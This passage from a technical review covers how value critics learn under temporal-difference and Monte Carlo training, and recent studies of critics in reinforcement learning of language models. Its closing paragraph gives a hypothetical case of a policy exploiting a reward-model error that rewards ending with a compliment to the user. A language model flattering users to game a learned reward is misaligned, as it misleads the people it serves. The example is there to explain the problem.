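| 100 | 31.86 | 31.35 | 50.25 | 49.75 |
| 500 | 49.91 | 49.41 | 50.25 | 49.75 |

At time 2, TD learning has the difference between the states almost right (0.49 instead of 0.50), but both values are about 49 too low. The low values have little effect on one-step advantages, because a one-step advantage is a TD error, and an error of 49 in both values changes it by only 0.49. For the same reason, a small TD loss is weak evidence that the values are right. Lyle and colleagues show that each pattern's contribution to the squared TD error has a factor of $(1-\gamma m)^2$, which is 0.0001 for the constant pattern and 3.96 for the alternating one.

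They also tested the order of learning on the mountain car problem, using a grid of discrete states. The value function of a near-optimal policy there is mostly smooth but has a sharp break. During tabular TD learning, the error on 25 patterns with negative eigenvalues shrank faster than the error on the 25 smoothest patterns.

### Smooth along transitions

Here, unlike with kernels, a pattern is smooth if its value at a state is close to its average value at the next state, however different the two states look. Lyle and colleagues give the example of a door between two levels of a video game. The last frame of one level and the first frame of the next may look nothing alike, but they are one step apart. Two positions on either side of a thin wall may look almost the same but be a long walk apart. Lyle and colleagues expect the two kinds of smoothness to agree in most tasks.

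The eigenvalue account also assumes that the transition matrix has a full set of eigenvectors. That fails when an episode never returns to an earlier state, as when a writer keeps adding words to a text. All the eigenvalues for unfinished states are then zero, which might suggest a rate of 1 for every error, but the equation has a different solution. Take a chain of states with a single reward of 1 at the end, no discounting and initial predictions of zero. At a state with $k$ more states between it and the end, the error that remains is a fraction

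$$e^{-t}\sum_{j=0}^{k}\frac{t^j}{j!}$$

of its initial size. The correction moves backwards by about one state per unit of time. At time 2, 13.5 per cent of the error remains at the last state and 98 per cent five states earlier. In a chain of 500 states, the first keeps half its error until about time 500.

### Mixing short and long returns

Between these two methods are targets that average returns over different numbers of steps. The parameter $\lambda$, familiar from generalised advantage estimation, sets the mixture: 0 gives one-step TD learning and 1 gives Monte Carlo learning. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, solves the table equation for such returns as an infinite series. On an eigenvector, each power of $P$ becomes a power of $m$, and the series adds up to a simple rate:

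$$1-(1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\lambda^{k-1}(\gamma m)^k \;=\; \frac{1-\gamma m}{1-\lambda\gamma m}.$$

| $\lambda$ | Rate for the constant error | Rate for the alternating error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 1.99 | 199 |
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 1.33 | 67 |
| 0.9 | 0.092 | 1.05 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 0.168 | 1.03 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*Rates for a discount factor of 0.99.*

Raising $\lambda$ to 0.95 removes most of the imbalance, though the constant error still takes about six times as long to shrink as with Monte Carlo learning. In the chain, the correction moves back an average of $1/(1-\lambda)$ states at a time. The error at the first of 500 states halves by about time 25 when $\lambda = 0.95$, and by time 0.7 when $\lambda = 1$.

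With $n$-step returns, errors shrink at the rate $1-(\gamma m)^n$, which can change the order of learning as well as the speeds. With ten steps, the constant and alternating errors both shrink at a rate of 0.096, because an alternating pattern returns to the same sign after an even number of steps.

### Adding a kernel

In a network with a fixed kernel $K$ and training on all states, the error follows

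$$\frac{dE}{dt} = -K(I-\gamma P)\,E.$$

In the simplest case, $K$ and $P$ have the same eigenvectors. A pattern with eigenvalue $k$ under $K$ and $m$ under $P$ is then learned at the rate $k(1-\gamma m)$, where the factor $k$ comes from the kernel and $1-\gamma m$ from the bootstrapped target. If the kernel favours patterns that are smooth along transitions, it speeds up learning of those patterns while the bootstrapped target slows it down. At a discount factor of 0.99, the constant error shrinks as fast as the alternating one only if its kernel eigenvalue is 199 times as large.

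Yang and colleagues found the same underfitting without bootstrapping, when only the kernel affects the order, so it doesn't contradict the result of Lyle and colleagues. In general, $K$ and $P$ have different eigenvectors, the rates have no simple formula, and the error may not shrink at all.

Lyle and colleagues also conclude that, for most of training, TD learning has fitted little that a smooth kernel can usefully extend to states outside the training data. Such a kernel extends smooth patterns well, but TD learning fits those patterns late. This reverses the usual argument for early stopping, which assumes that smooth patterns are fitted first.

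They illustrated the point with random walks on randomly generated graphs, using a kernel built from the 20 smoothest eigenvectors. When they fitted this kernel to the true values of some states, its predictions for the other states improved as they added more states to the training data. When the targets contained only the 20 least smooth eigenvectors, more data didn't help. The result was similar for returns over a few steps, which contain mostly local information. The kernel could represent only smooth functions, so its failure on rough targets follows almost directly from the design. The result for short returns is more informative, because TD learning uses those targets early on.

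### Targets from states that training never updates

A separate theorem covers a critic that trains on some states but takes part of its targets from others. Let $X$ be the set of states that training updates. At any state $z$, inside or outside $X$, the prediction follows

$$\frac{dV(z)}{dt} = \sum_{x\in X} K(z,x)\,\big[R(x) + \gamma (PV)(x) - V(x)\big].$$

In ordinary regression, predictions outside the training set depend on those inside it, but not the other way round. In temporal-difference learning, $(PV)(x)$ can include the value of a state outside $X$. Updates at other states change that value through the kernel, and the changed value then affects later updates.

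Lyle and colleagues simulated a ring of 50 states in which the agent always moves to the next state. The only reward was at state 25, and training updated only states 1 to 40. With a broad kernel and a discount factor of 0.99, TD learning diverged, for much the same reason that the offline critics studied by Yue and colleagues did. Monte Carlo learning with the same kernel was stable and predicted the values of the ten untrained states better than it did with a narrow kernel, although the broad kernel could not fit the jump in value at the reward.

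A very narrow kernel avoids divergence, but the gap in the training data then makes the critic wrong even about states where it fits its training targets perfectly. If states 41 to 50 stay at their initial value of zero, the target at state 40 is zero too, and the error spreads backwards. TD learning would value state 25 at 1 instead of 2.53, and states 26 to 40 at 0 instead of between 1.5 and 1.8. Monte Carlo learning would value all 40 training states correctly.

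### Measuring how widely an update spreads

The order of learning can't affect how a network generalises after training if its kernel is fixed, but it might in real networks, because early targets shape their features. Lyle and colleagues tested this in a small experiment by training networks on rapidly varying targets, then fine-tuning them on a value function. These networks interpolated badly between the training states.

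Lyle and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason. To second order, the finite size of gradient steps biases the weights towards values at which the loss has a small gradient. If neighbouring states have unrelated errors, as they tend to early in TD learning, a network can reduce the gradient by making the updates at different states independent. This part of the argument is informal. The same calculation contains a term that favours similar gradients at successive states, and they acknowledge that this term seems to have the opposite effect.

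To measure the effect in trained agents, they defined the update rank:

1. Take a sample of transitions from the agent's stored experience.
2. Perform one optimiser step on a single transition, record how much the prediction changes at every sampled state, and undo the step.
3. Repeat this for each transition and collect the changes in a matrix, with one row per transition.
4. Count the singular values of the matrix that exceed a tenth of the largest one.

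Each update to a table of values changes one entry, so the table has full rank if every transition has an error of similar size. A network with one adjustable weight has rank 1. If two states have equal errors and each has a kernel value of 1 with itself, the rank is 1 when the kernel value between them is 0.9 and 2 when it is 0.5. The measure uses the agent's optimiser, so it includes momentum and adaptive step sizes, which the neural tangent kernel leaves out. But it also depends on the current errors, so a state that the network already predicts correctly contributes almost nothing to the matrix, whatever its features.

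On Atari games, a standard deep Q-learning agent (DQN) started with a low update rank, which rose markedly within 5 million frames. In games with frequent rewards, the agents ended up with less interference than randomly initialised networks, and their update matrices looked like those of a lookup table. Agents that received no reward kept a low rank, which fits the theory because without rewards the targets have no fine structure to learn.

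The second set of measurements used ProcGen, a collection of 16 games with computer-generated levels. The agents trained on ten levels of each game with either PPO, using one network shared by the policy and the critic, or DAAC, which uses separate networks for the two. DAAC's critic had the highest update rank in every game, at least early in training. Removing the critic's gradients from the policy network lowered the policy's early update rank in several games.

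Some of the gap between critics and policies may come from their different types of output, because the matrix records changes in value for a critic and changes in action probabilities for a policy. PPO-style critics also usually learn from mixed returns, which weaken the effect that the theory predicts.

### Does less interference mean worse generalisation?

In *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020) compared interference with the generalisation gap, the difference between performance on training and test data. They measured interference with the neural tangent kernel. They trained classifiers on two image collections and built a reinforcement-learning task from the same images. The agent saw each image through an 8-by-8-pixel window, which it could move to uncover more, and had 20 steps to name the right class.

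With enough training images, Q-learning agents with lower interference tended to have a larger generalisation gap. In classifiers, lower interference went with a smaller gap, and the correlation across all runs was above 0.9. But when Bengio and colleagues pooled the Q-learning runs in the same way, the negative correlation was too weak to establish a trend. Ordinary regression on two other datasets also gave weak negative correlations, so the contrast may be partly due to the difference between classification and regression, rather than between supervised learning and TD learning. In most of the experiments, training set size explained nearly all the variation in the gap.

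Their measurements on three Atari games better isolate the effect of bootstrapping. They updated a network at one state and checked how the loss changed at states up to 30 steps away in the same recording. When the targets came from an already trained network, an update usually improved predictions for about ten steps in either direction. With ordinary Q-learning, the improvement was less than a tenth as large and faded faster, and with some optimisers predictions at neighbouring states got slightly worse. On Ms. Pac-Man, gradients at neighbouring states also became more similar as $\lambda$ approached 1.

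Bengio and colleagues suggest that this happens because neighbouring TD errors often have opposite signs. Suppose there are no rewards or discounting, and a critic predicts 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 at successive states. Each prediction is 1 below the next, so every update raises a value, and a broad kernel helps. If the predictions are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, the TD errors have the same size but alternate in sign, so a broad kernel that raises one value also raises its neighbours, which should fall. The second sequence contains the alternating pattern from the table of values, the pattern that TD errors exaggerate most. In their Ms. Pac-Man runs, agents with both high interference and frequent sign changes scored much worse than the others.

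Low interference is useful while targets are erratic, because local updates do not spoil nearby predictions. Lyle and colleagues likewise think that low interference may make training more stable but worsen generalisation.

### Distilling the finished values

Once training has produced good values, a developer can train a new network to predict them. Regression on fixed values doesn't have the factor $1-\gamma m$, so the new network's kernel alone determines the order of learning, and the network can learn smooth patterns first.

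Lyle and colleagues tried two versions of this on four Atari games, with teachers trained for 50 million frames. The student learned either all the teacher's action values or just to choose the same actions. Both kinds of student changed their actions less often than the teacher when the researchers added noise to the image or blended two images. The students that copied the teacher's actions were the most robust, and they matched or nearly matched its score in three of the four games.

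In experiments on ProcGen, new networks trained to reproduce the action probabilities of PPO agents matched or beat those agents on unseen levels, with clear gains in games such as Bigfish, Chaser and Climber.

These results support distillation as a remedy more strongly than they support the explanation. Distillation removes TD gradients, but it also gives the student fresh weights and fixed targets. Lyle and colleagues mention the fixed targets as part of the cause, and no experiment separates these factors. Update rank was also an imperfect guide to performance. Students that learned how much better each action was than the average had by far the lowest rank and scored well, but students that learned the full action values had a higher rank and also scored well.

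### Random futures and learning plateaus

The equations so far use expected updates, but real training uses sampled episodes. In *Loss Dynamics of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning*, Bordelon, Masset and colleagues (2023) calculate average learning curves that include the noise from sampling. Like the theory of Canatar and colleagues, their calculation uses methods from statistical physics and replaces the real features with Gaussian ones. It assumes a fixed policy, a critic that is linear in fixed features, and a batch of $B$ new episodes for each update.

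The speeds of learning come from the eigenvalues of the matrix

$$A = \Sigma - \gamma\,\Sigma_+,$$

where $\Sigma$ contains the average products of features at the same state and $\Sigma_+$ those of features at successive states. For a table, $A$ reduces to $I-\gamma P$, with each row weighted by how often the agent visits that state. In general, a task is easy if most of its value function lies on patterns that these features learn quickly. In a simulated grid, a critic learned the values for a widely spread reward faster than those for a concentrated one, as the theory predicted.

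Sampling noise then sets a floor under the error. Suppose a state leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or to one worth 2, with no immediate reward. Its correct value is $\gamma$, but even with that value the observed TD error is always $\gamma$ or $-\gamma$. The prediction never settles, and for a small learning rate $\eta$ its error has a variance of about

$$\frac{\eta\,\gamma^2}{2B}.$$

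Bordelon and colleagues derive the same scaling for the plateau, $\eta\gamma^2/B$, in the general case. They confirm the dependence on learning rate and batch size by evaluating a fixed policy on the mountain car problem. They contrast this plateau with supervised learning, where noise dies out once the network fits every label exactly. That contrast depends on the labels being noiseless. In the example, regression on observed returns would be just as noisy as TD learning, and if the next state were always the same, TD learning would have no plateau.

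The plateau makes slow patterns take more updates to learn. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, reducing a constant error to 1 per cent of its initial size takes about 4,600 updates per state. Lowering the plateau tenfold by reducing only the learning rate raises this to about 46,000. Bordelon and colleagues show that gradually decreasing the learning rate avoids the plateau, but if it decreases too fast, learning nearly stops before the critic reaches the right values.

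Another option is reward shaping, which adds terms to the rewards that shift the values by a known function. This speeds up learning if the part left to learn consists of fast patterns. In the example with A and B, shifting both values by 50 would remove the slow part and leave only the difference of 0.5 to learn.

### When the policy moves

Almost all of this theory fixes the policy. In actual training, a better policy changes both the rewards and the transitions, so the true values and the patterns themselves move. A simple case keeps the patterns fixed and lets the amount of one of them in the true value function grow by $c$ per unit of time. The critic then settles into a constant lag of

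$$\frac{c}{1-\gamma m}.$$

If an improving policy raises all values equally, the critic underestimates every state for as long as the policy keeps improving. When Monte Carlo estimates lag behind the true values by $c$, one-step TD estimates at a discount factor of 0.99 lag by $100c$, and estimates with $\lambda = 0.95$ lag by about $6c$. The lag again has little effect on one-step advantages.

Many algorithms, including the DQN agents in the Atari measurements, also freeze the targets for a while. If training fits each frozen target completely before computing the next, each round multiplies an error by $\gamma m$. Patterns with $m$ near zero disappear at once, the constant error shrinks by 1 per cent per round, and the alternating error shrinks just as slowly while changing sign every round. The order that Lyle and colleagues derived therefore applies to targets that move with every step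 or stay frozen only briefly.

St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026), in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, include both frozen targets and changing data in the kernel theory. They show that an infinitely wide network keeps the same kernel when training switches from one batch to another. Let $X$ be the current batch, $y$ its frozen targets and $s$ the time since the switch, with $Q_0$ for the predictions at the switch. The value of any state-action pair $z$ is then

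$$Q_s(z) = Q_0(z) + K(z,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\big(I - e^{-sK(X,X)}\big)\big(y - Q_0(X)\big).$$

When the batch changes, the current predictions become the new $Q_0$. Each prediction is therefore its initial value plus a correction from every batch so far, and the order of the batches affects the result. The targets use the best next action according to the frozen values, so the policy can change during training, but the theory requires deterministic transitions.

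St-Arnaud and colleagues ran small tests in a grid world where the agent must pick up a key and unlock a door, with extra rewards for intermediate goals. When they used the formula in place of a network, the training loss jumped whenever new data arrived and then fell back almost to zero. They also used the formula to search for state-action pairs with high predicted values and added these to the training data. After 1,000 learning steps on an 8-by-8 grid, this raised the average score over 100 episodes from 0.00 to 0.10 for DQN and from 0.74 to 1.02 for a variant that chooses actions more randomly.

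The higher scores suggest that the predictions were useful for exploration on this grid. But St-Arnaud and colleagues didn't compare the formula with the value estimates of a trained network of ordinary width, so how well the formula predicts real training remains untested.

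## Critics in reinforcement learning of language models

Critics for language models are easier to check than most critics, because a researcher can restore any state exactly by giving the policy the same prompt and partial response again. The researcher can then estimate the state's true value by averaging the reward over many sampled continuations. Recent studies using this method find that critics distinguish successful responses from failed ones fairly well but barely detect where in a response the reasoning goes wrong. Nearly all of these studies use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

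### The direction of value changes

Wang, Li and colleagues ran a large check of this kind in *TPPO*, published in October 2026. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model, on mathematics with PPO and examined it at five checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the policy wrote eight responses to each of 64 prompts. The researchers then sampled 128 continuations from each of nine points in every response, from 10 to 90 per cent of its length. They treated the share of continuations with a correct answer as the true value at that point.

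Between neighbouring points, the critic's prediction moved in the same direction as the sampled value 50.34 per cent of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91 per cent at the last.

Even a perfect critic would not score 100 per cent on this test, because sampling noise gives some small changes the wrong sign. If the true value rises by 0.02 from about 0.5, the sampled value rises only about 63 per cent of the time. But noise moves the score towards 50 per cent, so it can't explain a score below that. Such a score could arise if the critic's predictions drift in one direction along a response while most true changes go the other way. The later scores also cover fewer cases. The test skips intervals in which the sampled value doesn't change, and their share rose from 32 to 51 per cent, presumably because more partial responses always led to success or always led to failure.

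The critic can miss a large drop in value. In one response, the policy correctly wrote that for $a=0$ the equation becomes $\sin^2 x = 0$, but then claimed that the only solution is $x=0$, although every multiple of $\pi$ is a solution. Across this step, the sampled value dropped by 0.992, while the critic's prediction rose by 0.036. With 128 continuations, that drop could mean 127 successes before the claim and none after it.

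With $\lambda = 1$, the advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction. Suppose, for illustration, that the critic predicts 0.400 before the claim and the response fails.

| | Before the false claim | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled value | 0.992 | 0.000 |
| Critic's prediction | 0.400 | 0.436 |
| Advantage from sampled values | −0.992 | 0.000 |
| Advantage from the critic | −0.400 | −0.436 |

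The sampled values heavily penalise the start of the false claim but not the text after it. The critic penalises the later text slightly more than the mistake.

Averaged over many responses, this does less harm than the single case suggests. At $\lambda=1$ the critic supplies only a baseline, which shifts the advantages of all possible next tokens by the same amount and so cancels out of the expected gradient. (PPO's clipping and rescaling make the cancellation approximate.) The cost of a poor prediction is noise. If the true value is $v$ and the prediction is $\hat v$, the average squared advantage is

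$$v(1-v) + (v-\hat v)^2.$$

Just before the false claim, this is 0.008 with the right prediction and 0.36, about 45 times as much, with a prediction of 0.4. When $\lambda$ is below 1, the predicted changes enter the advantages directly, so errors in them systematically give tokens the wrong credit.

### One outcome for every prefix

These critics learn with $\lambda = 1$ from a single reward at the end of the response, so the observed target at every prefix is the final reward $R$. Because they do not bootstrap, neither the slow correction of shared errors nor divergence can explain their failure.

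Li and colleagues call the failure "value flattening" and trace part of it to an identity. If the critic predicts $v_1,\dots,v_T$ along a response, with average $\bar v$, the loss on that response is

$$\frac1T\sum_t (v_t-R)^2 = (\bar v-R)^2 + \frac1T\sum_t (v_t-\bar v)^2.$$

The last term penalises any variation within the response, whether or not the true value varied.

The identity alone can't explain flat predictions, because with unlimited data the true values still minimise the loss. Suppose an opening has a value of 0.8. In a fifth of responses the next step is a mistake that lowers the value to 0.1, and in the others a good step raises it to 0.975. Predicting 0.8 both before and after this step gives an average squared error of 0.16, while predicting the true values gives 0.099. But the critic can learn this difference only by comparing responses that share the opening and then diverge.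 A long prefix almost never occurs twice, so the critic has to rely on similarities between different texts.

A critic has difficulty learning different values for neighbouring prefixes, because their gradients are nearly the same. If the kernel, which is the inner product of these gradients, is 1 for each prefix with itself and 0.99 between the two, the critic learns the average of their values 199 times as fast as the difference between them. When a response fails because of a late mistake, training also lowers the predictions for the correct steps before it, and only training on other responses can raise them again.

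Li and colleagues' measurements fit this account. During training, the PPO critic became better at separating successful responses from failed ones, while its predictions varied less within each response. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports that, given one correct and one incorrect response from an early policy, a critic from late in a PPO run scored the correct one higher 94 per cent of the time.

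Li and colleagues also tested critics on FrozenLake, a grid world in which an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. The critics' predictions became smoother and less accurate as the grid grew, with the training settings held constant.

Their remedy is to train the critic at only three widely spaced positions in each response. Compared with ordinary PPO, this reduced the squared error by 36 per cent at a point 30 per cent of the way through a response, 11 per cent at 60 per cent and 21 per cent at 90 per cent. The critic predicted better with fewer training positions, which suggests that much of the usual training signal is redundant. But the change also weakens the variance penalty, so the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

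### A critic that adds up log-odds

Wang and colleagues changed how the critic computes its prediction. With a reward of 0 or 1, the value is a probability of success, and each new token is a piece of evidence about it. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\operatorname{logit} V(s_{t+1}) - \operatorname{logit} V(s_t) = \log\frac{P(a_t\mid s_t, R=1)}{P(a_t\mid s_t,R=0)}, \qquad \operatorname{logit} v = \log\frac{v}{1-v}.$$

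Suppose a partial solution has an 80 per cent chance of success, and the next token is a wrong digit that appears in 1 per cent of the successful continuations and 36 per cent of the failed ones. This divides the odds of success by 36, from 4 to 1/9, so the value falls from 0.8 to 0.1. If the model later corrects the error, the value rises again.

| Text | Increment | Sum (log-odds) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
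| Prompt | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Correct step | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Wrong digit | −3.6 | −2.2 | 0.1 |
| Further working | 0.0 | −2.2 | 0.1 |
| Correction | 4.4 | 2.2 | 0.9 |

The critic in Tracking-Value PPO outputs one number per position, adds up the numbers so far and converts the sum into a probability:

$$\hat V_t = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} f(s_i)\Big).$$

A critic that sums per-token increments needs to detect a mistake only once, because the drop stays in the sum, whereas an ordinary critic has to detect it again at every later token. Both learn from the same final outcomes, but the summing critic uses a cross-entropy loss instead of squared error. The training signal for each increment combines the errors of all the later predictions that depend on it, so different positions get different signals even though they share an outcome.

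With eight responses per prompt, the method averaged 41.6 per cent accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks for a 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 34.6 for PPO and 35.4 for GRPO. For an 8-billion-parameter model, it averaged 45.9 per cent, compared with 37.5 for PPO and 38.5 for GRPO. The method also beat PPO on a Llama model and on coding tasks.

These gains are large for a critic that is only slightly better at the task it was designed for. When Wang and colleagues trained critics on responses from one fixed policy, the new critic predicted the direction of change correctly 52.71 per cent of the time, compared with 50.70 per cent for a standard critic with the same loss. For changes larger than one standard error, the figures were 53.94 and 51.14 per cent. Always guessing the more common direction would score at least 50 per cent, so the new critic's accuracy is weak in absolute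 terms.

The loss function accounts for part of the gain. A standard critic with cross-entropy also trained a better policy than ordinary PPO, although the additive critic did even better. Adding increments doesn't help by itself, since the additive critic with squared error deteriorated early in training.

The learned increments also differ greatly from those in the table above. Wang and colleagues report that the critic's first output averaged −0.027 with a standard deviation of 0.005, and that later increments averaged −0.0005 with a standard deviation of 0.002. The predicted value therefore starts near 0.49 for both easy and hard prompts, and a one-token drop of 3.6 would be about 1,700 standard deviations. With average increments, the prediction falls to 0.36 after 1,000 tokens and 0.06 after 5,000. Part of what the critic learned may be that long responses tend to fail, which would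 make it a better baseline even if it detected no false steps.

Another reported improvement is probably not evidence of a better critic. From the second checkpoint on, the sign of the advantage agreed with a reference based on sampled values 15 to 20 percentage points more often than under PPO. But the new critic's predictions lie strictly between 0 and 1, so its advantage is positive for every success and negative for every failure, whatever it predicts. The reference has the same sign unless every continuation had the same outcome as the response, in which case the reference is zero and counts as a disagreement. The measure therefore depends mostly on how many prefixes still have an uncertain outcome. The reported gain closely follows the difference between the two policies in the share of intervals where the sampled value changed.

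| Checkpoint (step) | Gain in agreement of advantage signs | Difference in share of intervals with a change |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 15.3 | 13.8 |
| 300 | 16.6 | 14.8 |
| 400 | 19.9 | 19.8 |
| 500 | 19.4 | 18.9 |

*Percentage points, Tracking-Value PPO minus PPO, from the figures of Wang and colleagues.*

The gain more likely comes from more accurate levels. On competition problems, the new critic's predictions were closer to the sampled values at every position tested, which reduces noise when $\lambda=1$. The policy's gradients were also smaller, and its responses stayed varied for longer. The predicted changes also seem to contain some useful information, because the method kept its lead over PPO when the researchers set $\lambda$ to 0 and computed advantages for whole segments of text, a setting in which the policy learns mainly from those changes.

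### Reasoning, bins and internal states

*Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the critic more computation. An ordinary critic estimates the value of a partial solution in one pass through the network, though an accurate estimate may require working out the rest of the solution. Results from complexity theory suggest that some value functions are too hard for any transformer to compute in a single pass. These worst-case results may not apply to mathematics problems, but Shan and colleagues also tested standard critics directly. They trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the values of one fixed policy, with ten random seeds per size. Larger critics were hardly more accurate, and results varied sharply between seeds.

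Their own critic reads the problem, the partial solution and a note on the policy's size and recent success rate, then reasons in text and gives a score from 0 to 10. They trained it first to imitate reasoning written by GPT-5, then by reinforcement learning with a reward of $1-(R-\hat v)^2$. On problems like those in training, its squared error was 0.053, against 0.067 for a standard critic. On science questions, which neither had trained on, the errors were 0.030 and 0.058. It picked the best of eight possible next steps 33 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the standard critic and 12.5 per cent by chance.

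GPT-5, given the same prompt without further training, had an error of 0.129. A critic has to predict what this particular policy will do next, and a stronger model may not predict well which steps a weaker one will get wrong. In full training, the policy with the reasoning critic reached 51.9 per cent on six benchmarks, compared with 50.4 per cent for one with a standard pretrained critic. Each iteration with the reasoning critic took 2.1 times as much computation as ordinary PPO.

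*Start Classifying* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a design that uses less compute. The critic still makes a single pass, but it predicts a probability for each of 101 bins that cover the range of values. It trains with cross-entropy against a narrow bell curve around the observed return, which gives neighbouring bins some probability too. The policy update uses only the mean of the predicted distribution.

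Zhou and colleagues checked this critic against 256 continuations per prefix on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Its calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates, was 0.21, compared with about 0.26 for a critic trained with squared error. Average accuracy on five competition benchmarks rose from 15.9 to 18.7 per cent, and the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 38.5 to 48.1 per cent.

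The paper also reports that the standard critic gave failed responses an average advantage of −0.60 and successful ones only +0.23, whereas the new critic gave about −0.46 and +0.46. A critic that always predicted 0.5 would also produce symmetric averages, so symmetry alone doesn't show that a critic is good. These averages imply that the standard critic's predictions were about 0.17 higher on successes than on failures, and the new critic's only about 0.08 higher. The new critic's benefit seems to come from correcting a general overestimate rather than from telling good reasoning from bad.

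Cross-entropy with only two outcomes, success and failure, scored 15.5 per cent, slightly below squared error, whereas Wang and colleagues found that such a loss helped. Another control put the whole target in one bin and scored 14.9 per cent, while a third split it between the nearest two bins and scored 17.6 per cent. These last two designs differ little when every return is 0 or 1, so part of the variation between designs may be chance.

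Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, fit a linear regression instead of training a second network. Its inputs are hidden states that the policy already computes, averaged over the last tokens of the prompt and of the reasoning, and measures of the policy's uncertainty about its tokens. The regression predicts one success rate for the whole prompt, so it supplies a baseline but does not distinguish between steps of a response.

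When the baseline is computed from a response's own hidden states, the policy can learn almost nothing from a correct answer. If the answer's correctness can be predicted from those states, the baseline approaches 1 and the advantage approaches 0. Choi and colleagues therefore sample two responses to each prompt and compute each one's baseline from the other's hidden states. This version averaged 50.1 per cent on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.7 for a version that used one response and its own states, and 49.3 for PPO with a full token-level critic. A linear readout matched a critic as large as the policy, which suggests that the large critic's predictions within responses contributed little.

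### Why many developers dropped the critic

Researchers were already working around poor critics before these measurements. In *VinePPO* (2024), Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the critic's predictions during training with averages over sampled continuations. Later studies use the same method to measure critics. Li and colleagues say it improves credit assignment but requires more computation as responses get longer. Sampling eight continuations from each of nine evenly spaced points in a response requires as many new tokens as 36 full responses.

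In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), Yuan, Yue and colleagues kept the critic and studied how its training begins. Shan and colleagues summarise the work as addressing a biased starting point and the decay of the reward over long responses. The decay results from how mixed returns are weighted. With $\lambda=0.95$, the final reward has a weight of only 0.006 in the target 100 tokens earlier, and the critic's own predictions make up the rest.

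A biased start matters because the critic's early predictions have little to do with success. A critic copied from a reward model, for instance, has learned to score complete responses, and its output on partial ones may drift with their length. If the prediction rises by 0.001 per token just because the response is getting longer, then at $\lambda=0.95$ most tokens in a long response gain about 0.02 in advantage for continuing the text. The policy then learns to write longer responses, or shorter ones if the drift is downward.

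The remedies are to train the critic on a frozen policy's returns before joint training starts, and to use $\lambda=1$ for its targets. *Unlocking the Critic* reports that such pretraining raised the critic's explained variance from −32 to about 0.55. Explained variance is 1 minus the ratio of the variance of the critic's errors to the variance of the returns, so at −32 the errors had 33 times the variance of the returns. Shan and colleagues adopted both remedies and still found the standard critic inadequate.

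GRPO and related methods avoid these problems by using the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt as the baseline. This average needs no pretraining and can't lag behind the policy. It gives every token in a response the same advantage, but a critic whose estimates barely change within a response does little better.

Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Privy to the Foil*, combine the two approaches. Their critic evaluates a partial response using other responses to the same prompt, each marked as correct or incorrect. The policy never receives these other responses. They help because a real critic often can't solve the problem itself but can compare the partial response with a correct one. Liang and colleagues instead describe the benefit as extra information about the outcome, but responses to one prompt are sampled independently, so the others wouldn't help an ideal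 critic predict how this one will end.

Their comparison and three of those above show how standard critics, group averages and the new critics perform under the same conditions.

| Study and model | Standard critic | Group average | New critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B-Base | 37.5 | 38.5 | 45.9 |
| Shan and colleagues, Qwen3-8B-Base | 50.4 | 50.2 | 51.9 |
| Zhou and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 15.9 | 16.0 | 18.7 |
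| Liang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 43.5 | 46.2 | 50.3 |
| Liang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 47.9 | 49.3 | 51.6 |

*Average accuracy in per cent on each study's own mathematics benchmarks. The group method is GRPO in the first two rows and DAPO, a variant of it, in the others.*

Standard critics do no better than group averages in four of the five rows and barely better in the other, which supports developers' decision to drop them. The last column supports the view that critics failed because of their design and training, not because value prediction is useless. However, each new critic's inventors ran the comparisons and may have tuned their own method more carefully than the alternatives.

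Choi and colleagues add an argument about sampling. With a budget of $B$ responses per update and $m$ responses per prompt, the covariance of the gradient estimate is

$$\frac{1}{B}\,\Sigma_w + \frac{m}{B}\,\Sigma_b,$$

where $\Sigma_w$ describes the variation between responses to one prompt and $\Sigma_b$ the variation between prompts. If these are 4 and 1 for some weight, eight responses per prompt give a variance of $12/B$, compared with $5/B$ for one response to each of eight times as many prompts. This assumes an equally good baseline in both cases, which a group average can't provide with one response and a learned predictor might. Groups also become expensive when a single attempt takes many steps, as in long tasks with tools.

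### What a critic inherits from a reward model

In RLHF, a reward model's score replaces the automatic check. Scores are no longer 0 or 1, so the log-odds formula doesn't apply directly to the critic. If developers also add a KL penalty at each token, prefixes of the same response share its final score but don't have exactly the same target.

The critic learns to predict the learned reward, including its errors. If the score is the true reward $r^*$ plus an error $e$, and we leave out the KL penalty, the ideal prediction is

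$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}[r^*\mid s_t] + \mathbb{E}[e\mid s_t].$$

Suppose the reward model adds 1 to any response that ends with a compliment to the user. In a partial response, the next token raises the chance of that ending from 10 to 90 per cent without changing the true quality. A perfect critic's prediction rises by 0.8, and the token receives that advantage before the compliment is complete. A more accurate critic therefore helps the policy exploit the reward model's error sooner.

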